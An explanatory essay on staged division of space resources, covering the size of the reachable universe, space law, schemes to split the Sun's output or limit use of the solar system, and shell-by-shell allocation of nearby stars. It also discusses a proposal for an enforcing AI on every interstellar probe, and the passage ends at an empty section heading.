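# How much of space to divide first, and how to release the rest in stages

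## What would be divided, and what a staged division is

In a staged division of space, people share out some of the resources beyond Earth now and hold back the rest for later. A tranche is the part they divide at one time. They divide the first tranche immediately, and everything else is the remainder. A release rule sets the timing and size of each later tranche. A claimant is a person, state, organisation or possibly a digital mind with a right to a share. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI system or a copy of a human brain. No such division exists today. The idea has drawn attention because some researchers expect advanced AI to make large-scale settlement of space possible within decades, and because whoever settles a region first may be able to keep it permanently.

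### The reachable universe and the cosmic endowment

The most anyone could divide is the reachable universe, which is all the matter that probes leaving today could ever get to. It has an edge because space is expanding and, on the standard model of cosmology, the expansion is speeding up. The gap between a probe and a distant galaxy widens as the probe travels, and past a certain distance it widens too fast even for light to cross. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years from Earth. The observable region extends much farther, to 46.4 billion light-years, so fewer than 5% of the galaxies in it are still within reach.

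Ord estimated that the reachable universe holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) used rounder figures of 10 billion galaxies with around 100 billion stars each, or 10²¹ stars in total. The solar system has one star, so by number of stars the reachable universe is very roughly 10²¹ times as large. By starlight the ratio is closer to 10²⁰, because the average star is much dimmer than the Sun. The table uses Ord's estimates of power.

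| | Power (watts) | Share of all reachable starlight |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's energy use (2021 figure) | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 |

The Sun gives off as much energy in one second as humanity would use in about a million years at its current rate. If ten billion people split the Sun's output equally, each would get over 3,000 times what all of humanity uses now. Astronomers usually estimate that the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars, which would be at least ten per person. An equal share of everything reachable would be about 100 billion stars per person.

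The cosmic endowment is the usable part of all this, and nobody knows how large that part is. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which no one knows how to use, or plasma spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be unusable too. But stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can radiate 5.7%, so a count of starlight may greatly understate the available energy. The uncertainty matters less for a scheme that divides space by fractions, because at the largest scales every region holds about the same mix of ingredients.

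Holding most of space back for a while would lose very little of it. Ord calculates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or around three galaxies. Waiting a century would lose one part in 50 million, and losing 1% would take 50 million years. Ord thinks the proportion matters more than the number of galaxies for most purposes, and that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster, or a successful departure likelier, by one part in five billion. Speed makes a much bigger difference than an early start. Probes limited to a tenth of the speed of light would reach a tenth as far in every direction, and so only a thousandth as much matter.

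Distance creates a harder problem for later rounds. A probe that travels more than 8.2 billion light-years can never get a signal back to Earth, so only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough for anyone there to report back. An authority on Earth could send instructions to the other seven-eighths of the reachable universe, but it would never learn whether anyone there had followed them.

These numbers all assume that dark energy, the unexplained component that drives the acceleration, stays constant, but it may not. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps the positions of galaxies, with data on supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang. It reported compelling evidence that dark energy is weakening, and in one model it examined, the universe may eventually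 collapse. However, uneven matter might explain such results. *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy* (Macpherson and Valogiannis, 2026) simulated 20 observers in a lumpy universe where dark energy was constant on average, and one of them inferred values compatible with the survey's. The sample is small and the outcome was rare, but it shows that uneven matter can make dark energy appear to change. Ord expects roughly similar limits on the reachable universe if the expansion keeps accelerating, but if it slows enough, the number of reachable galaxies has no fixed ceiling. Because of this uncertainty, a count of galaxies would be a poor thing to write into an agreement.

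### Why the decision could come within decades

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technological progress will speed up from its present rate, which is too slow for anyone to need to settle the ownership of distant galaxies. They expect a century's worth of progress in less than ten years once AI systems can substitute for human researchers, and they call this period an intelligence explosion. They think one is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade of their writing.

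They then argue that energy and scarce materials are far more plentiful in the solar system than on Earth, so an industry that expands off the planet could outgrow everything on it. A country or company with a brief technological lead could therefore gain a lasting material advantage by getting there first, without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. They compare this to Russia, which enlarged its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and has kept much of the benefit through several changes of regime.

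The next step is settlement beyond the solar system. The first missions would not have to carry living people, because a small probe with enough information and machinery to build copies of itself could found a settlement and send out more probes. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for each galaxy on their count, to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. That is a small amount of energy only for someone who already collects a large part of the Sun's light, since a minute of the Sun's output equals some 60 million years of humanity's present energy consumption. But a single probe would need at most two or three days of that consumption, so a launch towards one nearby star would not have to wait for an industry that spans the solar system.

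Speed of settlement would matter less if latecomers could gain territory by bargaining or fighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first arrivals could keep what they settle, and the initial allocation would be permanent. This is called lock-in, meaning that an early decision can no longer be changed. The claim about defence seems to me the least secure step in the argument, because nobody has experience of fighting between stars.

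The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a similar burst of self-replicating probes in *Space governance* and calls the case for it very speculative. The technology does not exist yet, although no known law of physics rules it out. 80,000 Hours also considers a slower course, in which people spread to self-sustaining settlements over a century or more. Early rules would still matter then, much as a founding constitution does, but there would be time to amend them.

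Governments may set rules for space long before anyone settles it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to decide questions such as asteroid mining soon, and those decisions could become precedents for much larger claims. They propose restrictions on owning or using space resources. These could be temporary, or could take effect only when an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has grown to 1% of Earth's. The two would also require a high degree of international consensus for missions beyond the solar system. 80,000 Hours suggests that countries might agree on such remote matters more easily than on near ones, because governments care little about gains that are centuries away. But if governments come to believe that an intelligence explosion would bring those gains within decades, they will have a reason to haggle over them.

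### The law in late 2026

The main international agreement on space is the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967. Under Article II, no nation may appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space. The treaty has no procedure for sharing anything out. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to add more demanding rules on natural resources, but the biggest space powers did not join it.

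National laws have partly filled the gap. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens and companies property rights in the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates later passed laws with a similar aim. Defenders of these laws usually compare space mining to fishing, where a crew can own its catch without owning any of the sea. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for space exploration that the United States launched in 2020, also state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. More than 40 countries have signed them. China and Russia have a rival framework for their planned lunar base, and a United Nations working group on space resources is making slow progress.

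On 3 November 2026 President Trump issued a proclamation, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (White House, 2026). The full text, reprinted in Cowing's *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation* (2026), describes the solar system and everything beyond it as "the province of all humans" and open to exploration, development, use and permanent presence by American citizens, consistent with US law and the country's international obligations. It does not claim sovereignty or set out a method of allocation, and Smith's *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (2026) notes that it provides neither direction nor funding. Scott Pace, who directs the Space Policy Institute at George Washington University, told Smith that the wording fits the 1967 treaty but does not make space a global commons in law. The proclamation therefore has little practical effect, but it includes the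 sentence "The nation that leads in space will shape the future of humanity", which is close to the first-mover argument that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse.

Present law depends on the difference between owning a region and having permission to use it. An owner can keep others out, sell the region or pass it on, and normally holds it without a time limit. A user has permission for certain activities, perhaps for a fixed term, and someone else decides what happens afterwards. A staged scheme could give claimants title to the first tranche and allow only scientific probes into the rest, or it could grant only leases.

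A company that takes an asteroid apart under a mining permit leaves nothing to allocate in a later round. A settlement that nobody can dislodge has most of the benefits of ownership, whatever the terms of its permit. To keep the undivided remainder available for later rounds, an agreement would have to limit consumption and permanent settlement there, as well as formal title.

### The three choices in any staged scheme

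Anyone designing a staged division has to choose the size of the first tranche, the release rule, and the claimants in each round.

The first tranche could be as small as the solar system or as large as a substantial fraction of the reachable universe. Its absolute size determines how rich the claimants become straight away, and its share of the whole determines how much remains to be decided. If people divided the entire Milky Way tomorrow, they would become unimaginably rich and still leave about 99.9999999% of the reachable starlight undivided.

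A release rule can set a date, such as a hundred years after the first division, name a trigger (a condition that starts a release or a review), or leave the decision to a vote. The 1% threshold for the space economy that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention is a trigger, but they propose it for imposing restrictions, whereas a release rule would use a trigger to lift them. The rule also has to cover what happens if the date passes without agreement or the condition is never met. If the remainder then stays closed, there is no second division, and if it opens to whoever arrives first, the scheme has only postponed the race it was meant to prevent.

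The list of claimants can stay fixed or change from round to round. Suppose everyone alive today receives an equal share of the first tranche, and the next release comes a century later. If today's claimants and their heirs already hold the rights to that release, staging delays delivery without changing the distribution. If the list reopens, people born in the meantime can also claim shares. Each newcomer reduces the earlier claimants' shares, which gives those claimants a motive to block the release or keep the list short.

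Digital minds make the list of claimants harder to draw up because they can be copied. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a rule of one vote for each AI instance would give most political power to whichever digital minds copied themselves fastest. Equal shares of a tranche would reward copying in the same way, unless the designers fixed the number of shares beforehand or counted a group of copies as one claimant.

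## Dividing only the solar system at first

The smallest first tranche worth seriously considering is the solar system, meaning the Sun and everything that orbits it. Dividing only the Moon or a few nearby asteroids would leave out almost all the energy within reach, and so most of what anyone might race to take.

One existing proposal would split the Sun's light equally among all people. Another would limit how much of the planets, moons and asteroids people may use. Light and solid matter need different rules because using today's sunlight does not reduce tomorrow's, while iron that people build into habitats is no longer available to divide. A government could therefore reassign shares of sunlight every generation.

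### An equal share of the Sun

Dividing the Sun's output of 4 × 10²⁶ watts equally among eight billion people would give each person 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules), an average of 19 trillion watts. One person's share of the Sun would be around 2,500 times what all of humanity uses. With Ord's lower figure for human energy use, the ratio would be about 4,000.

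Nobody could use a share this large at home, because catching it all at Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 35 million square kilometres of collectors, an area larger than Africa. In practice, the share would be a claim on income from other people's collectors.

*Splitting the Sun Equally*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches how the income might arise. The writer traces the idea to a podcast from January 2026, probably one with MacAskill. Everyone would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's output. People with solar panels could collect up to their share for free but would have to rent anything beyond it. Each person would set a price for their slice in a central database, and the state would match anyone who needed more with the cheapest slice available. The writer compares the result to the payments Alaskans receive from oil, but larger.

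The writer raises most of the objections. The first is that legal obstacles could slow solar power in space when everyone would gain from more of it. A company that collected even 1% of the Sun's light would make whatever it sold extremely cheap. But the pricing rule would keep this burden small. Such a company would need about 90 million slices, and the owners of the other 8.9 billion would undercut one another to find a tenant. Rents would stay close to zero until collectors took in most of the Sun's light. The drawback is that everyone's income from the scheme would also stay close to zero until then. A fixed charge per watt would pay people sooner, but it would bring back the early burden.

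Copied minds are a harder problem. If digital minds count as people, one of them could buy computing power, run a million copies of itself, use their slices to manipulate the market and then archive the copies. Shares could be diluted a lot before anyone became poor. With a trillion claimants, each would still get about 20 times as much energy as all of humanity uses now, and with around 20 trillion, each would get about as much as humanity uses now. But 20 trillion is only about eleven doublings from eight billion, which might not take long for minds that can copy themselves.

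One reader of the post replied that people should be able to assign their shares directly to large projects, such as making Mars habitable or founding a colony at Alpha Centauri. The reader called this staking, after the practice of pledging cryptocurrency to support a network. The reader argued that a ten-billionth of the Sun is useless to an individual on Earth, and would provide only absurd luxury if someone managed to consume it. Very large projects need energy on that scale, so it may be simpler to let people choose a project than to make each project raise money to pay them rent.

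The reader conceded that this gives up many advantages of a market, but thought that markets would matter less in an economy with such enormous basic incomes, probably run by AI systems. The loss could still be serious, because pledges would measure how popular a project is rather than how much people value its use of energy, as rents would, and a popular project can waste a great deal. Staking also conflicts with anonymous matching, a safeguard that the post considers. If owners can choose who uses their slice, a solar company could make a cheap lease a condition of employment. Anonymous matching would prevent that, but a person who stakes a share has to name the recipient. Under a staged division, a pledge to Alpha Centauri would use the first tranche to settle the remainder, so the release rule would have to specify whether that is allowed.

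### The one-eighth rule

*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposed that humanity use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. The rule covers planets, moons, rings, comets and asteroids. It excludes the Sun's material and perhaps Jupiter's, which may be too hard to extract because of the planet's gravity. The limit applies to the total, so people could use up one asteroid and leave another alone.

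The rule is meant to prevent a crisis of depletion, and it does not assign ownership of the eighth. The limit applies while economic growth is exponential. It could lapse if the economy reached a reliably steady state or if people found a dependable way to stop growth when they chose. The other seven eighths therefore resemble a reserve that could be released if either condition were met.

The argument starts from how exponential growth uses up a fixed stock. At 3.5% a year, an economy doubles in about 20 years and is 31 times larger after a century. If the use of a resource grows at that rate, it goes from one eighth of the stock to all of it in three doublings, so only about 60 years remain when 87.5% of the stock is still untouched. Elvis and Milligan think people are bad at seeing this coming, and cite population growth and climate change as problems that people tried to control late.

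They want at least two doublings of warning and settle on three. A limit of 1/16 or 1/32 would give more warning, but a small error in the growth rate makes a large difference over that many doublings, and people might dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

The 3.5% comes from the history of iron and steel production. World output went from about half a million tons of pig iron in 1800 to half a billion tons of steel in 1994. That is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings in roughly 200 years.

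The date of the limit comes from comparing the main asteroid belt with mines on Earth. On their estimate the belt holds about 10¹⁸ tons of iron, while usable reserves on Earth were 82 billion tons in 2017. An eighth of the belt's iron is then more than a million times Earth's reserves. A million is almost exactly 20 doublings, so at 20 years each the limit is 400 years away. (At one point the paper gives 17 doublings, which would make it 340 years.)

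This calculation assumes space mining starts at the scale of today's iron mining on Earth, but it would start from almost nothing. If miners began with a millionth of today's output, or about 2,000 tons of ore a year, they would need another 20 doublings to reach that scale, and the 400 years would become 800.

How long the first tranche lasts depends much more on the growth rate than on where the tranche's boundary lies. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the main belt, but that would add only about three doublings, or 60 years. The Oort Cloud, a much more distant reservoir of comets, would add about four more doublings.

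### The same sum with automated industry

Automation could make growth far faster than 3.5%. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including building more machines. In that calculation, physical output doubles roughly every year, every 20 months if half the output goes to consumption, and closer to every two years without fossil fuels. For a slower case, robot production currently doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* The table applies these rates to Elvis and Milligan's 20 doublings before the limit and three after it.

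| Growth assumption | Doubling time | Years until one eighth is in use | Years from there to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron use since 1800 | 20 years | 400 | 60 |
| Robot production today | 3 years | 60 | 9 |
| Automated industry, no fossil fuels | about 2 years | 40 | 6 |
| Automated industry, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 33 | 5 |
| Automated industry, maximum growth | 1 year | 20 | 3 |

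The lower rows are rough estimates. Binder modelled factories on Earth with 2017 production methods, and nobody has yet run a commercial mine in space. Robot production is also growing from a small base, which is easier than doubling the world's use of iron. But a slow start would not help much, since beginning at a millionth of today's iron output adds 400 years in the top row and only 20 years in the bottom one.

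Elvis and Milligan's rule fails in the bottom row because it guarantees governments a number of doublings rather than the number of years they need. If a transition takes N years and the economy doubles every d years, the limit has to be 2^(−N/d) of the stock. With annual doubling, ten years' notice requires a limit of about one thousandth of the stock. Sixty years' notice would require people to stop after mining about one ton of the belt's iron, which is practically no mining at all. Advanced AI might shorten the transition by helping people plan it, but rival governments would still have to agree to it.

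The rule also depends on preparation that would not be finished in time if growth were fast. Elvis and Milligan want a full inventory of the solar system before anyone decides which eighth to use, and suggest finishing it in about 40 years. Nearly 200 worlds are massive enough for gravity to have made them round, and visiting each of them once would take 130 years at the present rate of 15 planetary missions a decade. If use doubled every year, the asteroid belt's accessible iron would be gone after 23 years.

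They argue for adopting the rule early, before anyone has a vested interest in opposing it. That is still good advice if growth is fast, but there would be much less time to follow it.

Sunlight would run short later than asteroid iron. The Sun's whole output is about 2 × 10¹³ times humanity's present energy use, so use would have to double 44 times to reach it. That would take nearly 900 years at the historical growth rate of iron, or 44 years with annual doubling. *Splitting the Sun Equally* doubts that the scheme would be very useful this century, which is probably right unless growth comes close to the rates Binder describes.

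### The case for stopping at the solar system

A single set of laws could plausibly govern the solar system. A signal from Earth reaches Neptune in about four hours but would take more than four years to reach the nearest other star. Courts could hear disputes, and inspectors could check who was collecting what. *Splitting the Sun Equally* also points out that large solar farms are hard to hide.

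Drawing the line at the solar system has a precedent. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), which the General Assembly adopted, extends its provisions to other celestial bodies "within the solar system, other than the earth". However, the agreement's treaty record lists only 17 parties, so the precedent is for the wording more than for general consent to it.

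Requiring international consensus for missions beyond the solar system, as MacAskill and Moorhouse want, would protect everything outside it. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, suggests writing this requirement into new space laws or treaties and applying it to ownership claims as well as travel. Forethought thinks such a clause could be added without much resistance, presumably because few governments expect to need it soon.

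An agreement would also have to define where the solar system ends. By Elvis and Milligan's figures, the Oort Cloud is about a twentieth as far away as the nearest star, so a signal would take about eleven weeks to reach it. A boundary just beyond the Kuiper Belt would be easier to police and would leave out little of immediate use.

The solar system is also large enough to make everyone rich, although people may still want more. If it were divided badly, the other stars could still be divided better. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that even if owners later traded or gave away star systems, the outcome would depend heavily on who started with what. Dividing only the solar system at first limits how much people can lock in before they have any experience of dividing space.

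Mistakes in dividing the solar system could still affect everyone now alive, because everyone lives there. A country that took most of its resources could also outgrow all the others and carry that advantage into the next round of division.

### The case against

The Sun is a single object, so splitting it equally would be hard in practice. Most designs for collecting a star's whole output use a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors in orbit, because a solid shell that size could not survive. To catch light going in every direction, the collectors need orbits tilted at many different angles, and those orbits can cross without careful control.

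Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, worked out what happens if the guidance systems fail and the orbits become random. For a thick swarm, the average time before something hits a given collector is roughly

t ≈ T / (2πF)

where T is the time one orbit takes and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. At Earth's distance from the Sun, T is one year. A full swarm has an F of 1, so t is about two months, and at 1% coverage it is 16 years. Destruction would come sooner than that, because each collision throws out fragments that hit other collectors. Lacki estimates that a full swarm around a star like the Sun would be dust within days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise concludes that a filled swarm on random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

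Working guidance systems could prevent this, so it is possible to share the Sun. But eight billion owners would need a common traffic control system, and one owner's neglect could destroy everyone else's property.

The owners would also affect Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that a complete sphere of solar cells would have to lie outside Earth's orbit for life here to survive, and that it would still warm the planet. A partial sphere at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3 °C. Under an equal split, 320 million people, slightly fewer than live in the United States, would together own that 4%, so they could cause this warming for everyone without exceeding their share.

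Position matters too, because collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out. A workable share would have to specify an orbit, limits on shading and heat, and a duty to maintain the collectors, as well as a number of watts.

Rights to sunlight are also of little use without material for collectors. Peters' partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, over 40 times Elvis and Milligan's estimate of the asteroid belt's mass. The silicon would have to come from planets or large moons, so whoever controlled those bodies could charge the owners of sunlight for access.

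The Sun might also become a source of material. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and considers using that mass to build computers. Dividing the sunlight equally doesn't settle whether anyone may dismantle the Sun, and doing so would end the light that everyone else was sharing.

Even a perfect division of the solar system would leave almost all of the cosmic endowment undivided. *Splitting the Sun Equally* has no rule for other stars. The writer expects this gap to encourage activity around Alpha Centauri and thinks that is probably good, because people who had settled more than one star system would be much harder to wipe out. Closing all other stars until a later stage would delay that protection, but leaving them open would reserve nothing for later stages.

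## Including nearby stars in the first division

A larger first division could include the nearest stars. A July 2026 post on LessWrong suggests that people allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave the rest unassigned. Some future competition or civic process would assign the shell between 1,000 and 2,000 light-years, then the one between 2,000 and 3,000, and so on.

The writer objects to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the wealth people hold when advanced AI arrives turns into permanent ownership of galaxies. If politics requires the first round to follow existing wealth, the writer would accept that, so long as most resources are left for later rounds, when people could correct earlier mistakes. The writer concedes that later rounds would need some adjustment for people who had used their early holdings to enhance their abilities. The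 writer also proposes a ban on selling shares, and readers of the post worried about people who copy themselves to collect more. The writer doesn't say when the later rounds would happen or who would run them.

### The size of the first shell

The first tranche would be a ball 2,000 light-years across with the Sun at its centre. *The Fifth Catalogue of Nearby Stars (CNS5)* (2022) lists 5,230 stars within 25 parsecs (about 82 light-years) and estimates a density of 0.0799 stars per cubic parsec. At that density, the ball would hold 9.6 million stars. *Counting mass with Gaia* (2025) used a sample of 302,449 stars within 100 parsecs, measured by the Gaia space telescope. Scaling that sample up by volume gives 8.7 million.

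Both figures are somewhat too high, because the Milky Way is a disc and its stars thin out above and below the middle. *Structural Parameters of the Thin Disk Population from Evolved Stars* (2025) reports an earlier estimate of 300 parsecs (almost 1,000 light-years) for the disc's scale height, the height at which the density drops to about 37% of its value in the middle. The top and bottom of the ball are therefore noticeably emptier than its centre. Allowing for this gives about 7 million stars. Most of them are red dwarfs, which give off less than a tenth of the Sun's light.

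Seven million stars are at most one in 14,000 of the stars in the Milky Way. If they were divided equally among everyone now alive, about 1,100 people would share each star.

An agreement should probably list the stars by name instead of giving a distance. Stars often move at tens of kilometres per second relative to the Sun, and at 30 kilometres per second a star covers 100 light-years in a million years. Some would cross a boundary set by distance while the agreement was still in force.

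### How later shells grow

If stars were spread evenly through space, the number within n shells would grow as n³. The nth shell would hold n³ − (n − 1)³ times as many stars as the first, so the second would hold 7 times as many and the tenth 271 times as many. In a flat disc the number grows as n², so the nth shell holds 2n − 1 times as many stars as the first, or 3 times for the second and 19 times for the tenth.

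The real neighbourhood lies in between, because the disc is too thick to look flat from within the first shell. If the density falls off exponentially with a scale height h, the number of stars within a distance R of the Sun is proportional to

x² − 2 + 2(1 + x)e^(−x), where x = R/h.

The table uses this formula, with a scale height of 300 parsecs, for its last two columns.

| Shell (light-years) | Uniform space | Flat disc | Disc with real thickness | Approximate stars |
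|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 million |
| 1,000–2,000 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 33 million |
| 2,000–3,000 | 19 | 5 | 10 | 65 million |
| 3,000–4,000 | 37 | 7 | 14 | 96 million |
| 9,000–10,000 | 271 | 19 | 40 | 270 million |
| First ten together | 1,000 | 100 | 205 | 1.4 billion |

The estimates leave out the crowding of stars towards the galaxy's centre, which would make the later shells somewhat richer.

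The pattern ends at the edge of the disc. Beyond about 75,000 light-years there is little except a thin halo of stars and some small satellite galaxies until Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. For more than 2,000 consecutive rounds, there would be almost nothing to hand out. Reaching the edge of the reachable universe would take 16.5 million rounds. Fixed-width shells are therefore a plausible way to divide the Sun's neighbourhood but a poor one for everything else.

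Within the neighbourhood, the first round is always the smallest. This is an attraction of the scheme because people would make their first decisions, when they know least, about only half a percent of what the first ten rounds would cover.

However, later rounds quickly become less able to correct early ones. The second shell holds five times as many stars as the first, and the third holds 1.6 times as many as the first two combined. But the fourth holds slightly fewer than the previous three combined, and the tenth only about a quarter as many as the previous nine. A group that got nothing in the first nine rounds could win all of the tenth and still be far behind. If the first division is unfair, the next two rounds offer most of the chance to repair it.

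A larger round would not necessarily mean larger shares either. Ships from Earth would need at least 1,000 years to reach the second shell. If the shell were divided when they arrived, and the number of claimants had grown by 0.2% a year, there would be more than seven times as many claimants for five times as many stars.

### Orders that take years to arrive

Governments could work around signal delays inside the solar system. A signal takes 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, according to an essay in The Space Review. But a signal to the edge of the first shell would take a thousand years.

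Punishing an offence at another star takes at least twice as long as a signal takes to travel between that star and Earth, because the news must reach Earth before a force can set out. For Alpha Centauri, just over four light-years away, the response would take more than eight years. If the offenders' industry doubled every year, as in Binder's fastest case, it would be over 300 times larger by the time the force arrived. At the edge of the first shell, the response would take 2,000 years.

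Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that no government could rely on detecting and punishing offences across millions of light-years. It cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the length of a nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia. A signal to even the nearest star takes about 17 times as long.

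The comparison is loose, since nobody knows how quickly an empire weakens as delays grow, and people who lived for thousands of years might tolerate slower government. But even they would find it hard to hold the votes that the shell scheme requires. If everyone in the first shell voted on how to assign the second, the question would take up to 1,000 years to reach the voters, their votes would take as long to return, and the result would take as long again to reach them.

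### What existing law and politics allow

Haqq-Misra points out in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) that the Outer Space Treaty, including its ban on claiming territory, also applies to other stars. Under the treaty, each state must authorise and continually supervise its companies' activities, and it keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers and the people aboard. States may also inspect one another's installations, but the treaty describes these inspections as visits, which would hardly be feasible at another star.

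A new treaty could in principle do better, but Haqq-Misra doubts that one would succeed. From the record of agreements about the Moon, the seabed and Antarctica, he predicts that some or all of the major spacefaring states will oppose any new organisation with authority over space activities. He also predicts that these states will never all accept compulsory sharing of resources, and that too few of them will join new space treaties for the treaties to matter. The United States, for instance, has stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, which set up an international authority for seabed resources.

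The shell scheme would probably need a body to run each round and an agreement among all spacefaring states to leave the remainder alone, so these predictions count heavily against it. But Haqq-Misra calls them a working hypothesis, and they are based on only a handful of cases. Antarctica also gives some hope, because the states active there reached an agreement that has worked without any higher authority. A small group of states able to launch interstellar probes might do the same, with each controlling launches from its own territory.

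Distance would also limit Earth's control over settlements at other stars. A settlement on Mars could get supplies from Earth about every 26 months, when the planets are closest, but settlers at another star would have to make everything they need. Earth therefore could not cut off their supplies, which is one of the mildest sanctions. Haqq-Misra expects that communication delays may inevitably require interstellar missions to make some decisions for themselves.

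### One settlement's danger to all the others

Settlements' autonomy matters more if one settlement could harm others. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that some disasters could spread across a galaxy. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Another is a swarm of self-replicating machines built to find and eliminate civilisations.

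The argument depends on the number of settlements. If each has a chance p of causing such a disaster in any century, the chance that N independent settlements all avoid it for t centuries is

(1 − p)^(Nt).

If p is one in a billion, a single settlement would take almost 70 billion years to reach a 50% chance of disaster, but seven million settlements, one for each star in the first shell, would take about 10,000 years. JordanStone concludes that for a civilisation spread across a galaxy the probability is effectively 100%, if such disasters are possible.

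Such disasters may not be possible. JordanStone guesses a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible, and Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thought that most of the disasters it lists either allow some defence or depend on shaky physics. The formula also assumes that p stays constant. If settlements kept getting safer fast enough, the total risk would level off below certainty. The "probably" in that title therefore seems too strong, but even a small chance of losing the galaxy is a good reason to agree on rules before leaving the solar system.

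JordanStone expects attackers to have the advantage in conflicts between star systems, while MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that defenders will. There is a case for early rules either way, because one settlement can destroy others if attackers have the advantage, and nobody can stop a settlement that tortures digital minds on a vast scale if defenders do.

JordanStone proposes a ban on interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern it. The system of government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also have to meet three requirements that JordanStone says "basically describe God": knowing every route to catastrophe, observing all activity along those routes and having the power to stop it.

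### An enforcing AI on every probe

Forethought published its proposal on 26 August 2026, developing an idea the AI Futures Project had mentioned in passing. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short legal code. Forethought calls this AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only provides defence, protects property and enforces contracts. The code would require settlers to respect property rights and forbid them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise they could govern themselves as they liked.

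The AI would remain more powerful than anyone else in the settlement. To do so, it might have to monitor heavy industry and ensure that any new superintelligent AI either supported it or could not interfere with it. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself, so every later wave of settlers would carry one. It could also block launches that broke rules against wasteful racing. Settlers could ask it to enforce contracts with other star systems, and it might collect taxes for public goods. Legitimate authorities could send it new rules.

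Such an AI would fill two gaps in the shell scheme. Someone on Earth who received a star 500 light-years away would not learn of a theft for 500 years, so ownership would mean little without an enforcer at the star. The AI could also keep settlers out of the second shell until that shell was released. A decision on Earth to open it would take 1,000 years to reach settlers at the boundary, so the authorities would have to decide a millennium ahead or build the release rule into the AI before it left.

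Forethought acknowledges that the proposal is itself a form of lock-in. If the code covers too much and is hard to change, it could block moral and social progress. If it covers too little or is easy to change, people will find ways around it or rewrite it for their own ends.

Identical AIs would also share any flaw, and each would be the strongest power in its star system. Using several designs would limit the damage from one bug but raise the chance that at least one design was faulty. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all settlements, over the whole future, to be well below one. For the first shell alone, that would require each AI's lifetime chance of failure to be well below one in seven million. Forethought accepts that perfect reliability is not possible today but hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software may eventually provide it.

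Surveillance would probably have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility, and some people would value a future under such surveillance less. Forethought would not trust any present government with this power. It would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the AIs would enforce only the narrow code. It suggests that the AIs could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has put galaxies out of contact with one another. That would not help in the first shell, because gravity holds the stars of the Milky Way together.

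Even a short code may be hard to write. A comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, quotes the scenario's space supplement as saying that working out exactly what counts as torture or slavery might take serious reflection by a superintelligent AI. Politics could also weaken the code. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which proposes a similar AI for Earth, suggests that getting China's agreement might require an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Governments could demand similar exceptions for their own settlers, and any they won would be very hard to withdraw once the probes had left.

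### Before anyone leaves

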